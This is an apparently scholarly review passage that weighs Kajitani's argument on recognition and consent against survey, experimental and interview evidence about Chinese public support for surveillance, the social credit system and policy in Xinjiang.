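Hegel's account of recognition poses a problem for Kajitani. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit*, a master forces a bondsman to acknowledge him and finds the acknowledgement worthless, because it comes from someone he does not regard as an equal. Byler's Uyghur contacts said they would act friendly towards a visiting official because they were terrified of being reported. In the villages, children shouted "I love China" when the visitors arrived. If institutions rest on *mutual* recognition, these displays do not count as recognition, and Kajitani could use his theory to argue more strongly against the camps than he does in his reply.

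The practical case for dialogue is better. At the UN Human Rights Council in July 2019, 22 countries criticised China's policy in Xinjiang and 37 defended it. By June 2021 the numbers were 44 and 69. Kumakura suspects that some of China's defenders wanted economic rewards or disliked Western interference, so the count is weak evidence of what they thought of the camps. Still, most governments that took a side defended China, which gives some support to Kajitani's view that declaring a norm universal does not make others accept it. Kumakura also fears that accusations of genocide will deepen Beijing's suspicion that its minorities are working with foreign powers. These are reasons to choose words with care, and perhaps to talk more, but they don't show that critics should hold back until the two sides recognise each other.

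### What acceptance is worth

Kajitani could reply that outsiders have no business overruling what most Chinese people think. This depends on how well anyone knows what they think.

The headline survey figures support the book. ChinaFile's *Keep Smiling!* cites a nine-country survey in which Chinese respondents were the least likely to call national security laws "highly intrusive" on privacy. Only 2.8 per cent did, while 64.7 per cent thought the laws not very intrusive or not intrusive at all. *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka 2019) found that wealthier, better-educated, urban and older people approved most of China's social credit system, a patchwork of mostly local schemes that reward "trustworthy" conduct and punish the opposite, for example by keeping people off trains or denying them loans. The better-off saw it as a source of benefits and honest dealing rather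 than a threat to privacy. This is good evidence that people accept surveillance because they gain from it.

Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, tested another explanation, that people approve of social credit because they don't know how the state can use it. In 2019 they surveyed 750 students at three universities. They randomly assigned the students to a control group or to one of three groups, which read about the system's role in keeping order, its role in political repression, or both. The examples of keeping order included punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident, and the examples of repression included punishing a citizen who had criticised the government.

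Learning about repression lowered support for the social credit system by 12 per cent, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*, a summary from a Stanford research centre. Average support was 7.5 out of 10, so it fell to roughly 6.6. The fall was larger among students who relied only on state media. Reading about order did not raise support. Of the 646 state media reports on social credit that the researchers examined, about 18 (2.8 per cent) were negative, and only one mentioned possible political repression, although at least ten local governments had written punishments for petitioners or protesters into their rules.

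The experiment weakens the book's explanation more than its description. Some of the support came from ignorance, but most of it remained after participants read the new information, at least among these students and after a single short text. *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system* (Xu, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 1,600 people in China. Support fell in that experiment too when participants read a Western account of the system and learned that it monitored social behaviour.

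Interviews give a better idea of what the support consists of. In *Digital surveillance is omnipresent in China*, an article for The Conversation, Ollier-Malaterre describes interviewing 58 people in 2019. She found them through colleagues at universities in Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu. Almost all of them complained that their fellow citizens lacked "moral quality". They described the government as a benevolent parent and surveillance as a way to make people behave. This supports the paternalist part of the thesis more than the part about convenience.

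The same people also expressed frustration, fear and anger. Nearly 90 per cent mentally distanced themselves from surveillance, for example by ignoring it, telling themselves they were too unimportant to watch, or deciding that nothing could be done.

Guo and Kostka (2025), in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, measured happiness directly. In the summer of 2023 they showed 4,507 people in China a story about someone called Xiao Zhang and asked how they would feel in the same position. The control group's version mentioned neither surveillance nor censorship, while in the other eight Xiao Zhang came across one or both. Happiness fell in all eight groups. Negative emotions rose significantly in only three, and in each of those Xiao Zhang discovered that the authorities were recording his or her own payments, journeys and chats.

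A story about an invented person cannot show how happy people are in daily life, when they may rarely think about surveillance. But it does suggest that they are content partly because they don't think about it.

Participants turned against the surveillance in the story much more than against the government's real policies, and most of the effects on attitudes to those policies were not statistically significant. Guo and Kostka suggest that participants were hiding their opinions, or that they were making excuses for a system they had to live with. The story may also simply not have changed their minds about real life. If people were hiding their opinions, ordinary surveys overstate support for surveillance by an unknown amount. Even stated approval is not universal. *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka, 2023) found a small but significant group of sceptics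 that earlier studies had overlooked.

A lack of protest is even weaker evidence of consent. Xu (2023) combined experiments with a national survey and a study of the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion. He found that digital surveillance discourages people from taking part in politics, and argued that it can spread quickly without much resistance because it is unobtrusive. His argument fits the book's account of architecture, but his finding means that surveillance can itself produce the calm an observer might take for consent.

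People in Guo and Kostka's experiment generally minded surveillance more when it was aimed at them personally than when it covered everyone. In a separate interview for the study, one person approved of cameras in public places, saying that only criminals would mind them and that ordinary people had done nothing wrong. The officials who stayed in Uyghur homes noted the length of a daughter's dress and asked whether the family knew anyone abroad.
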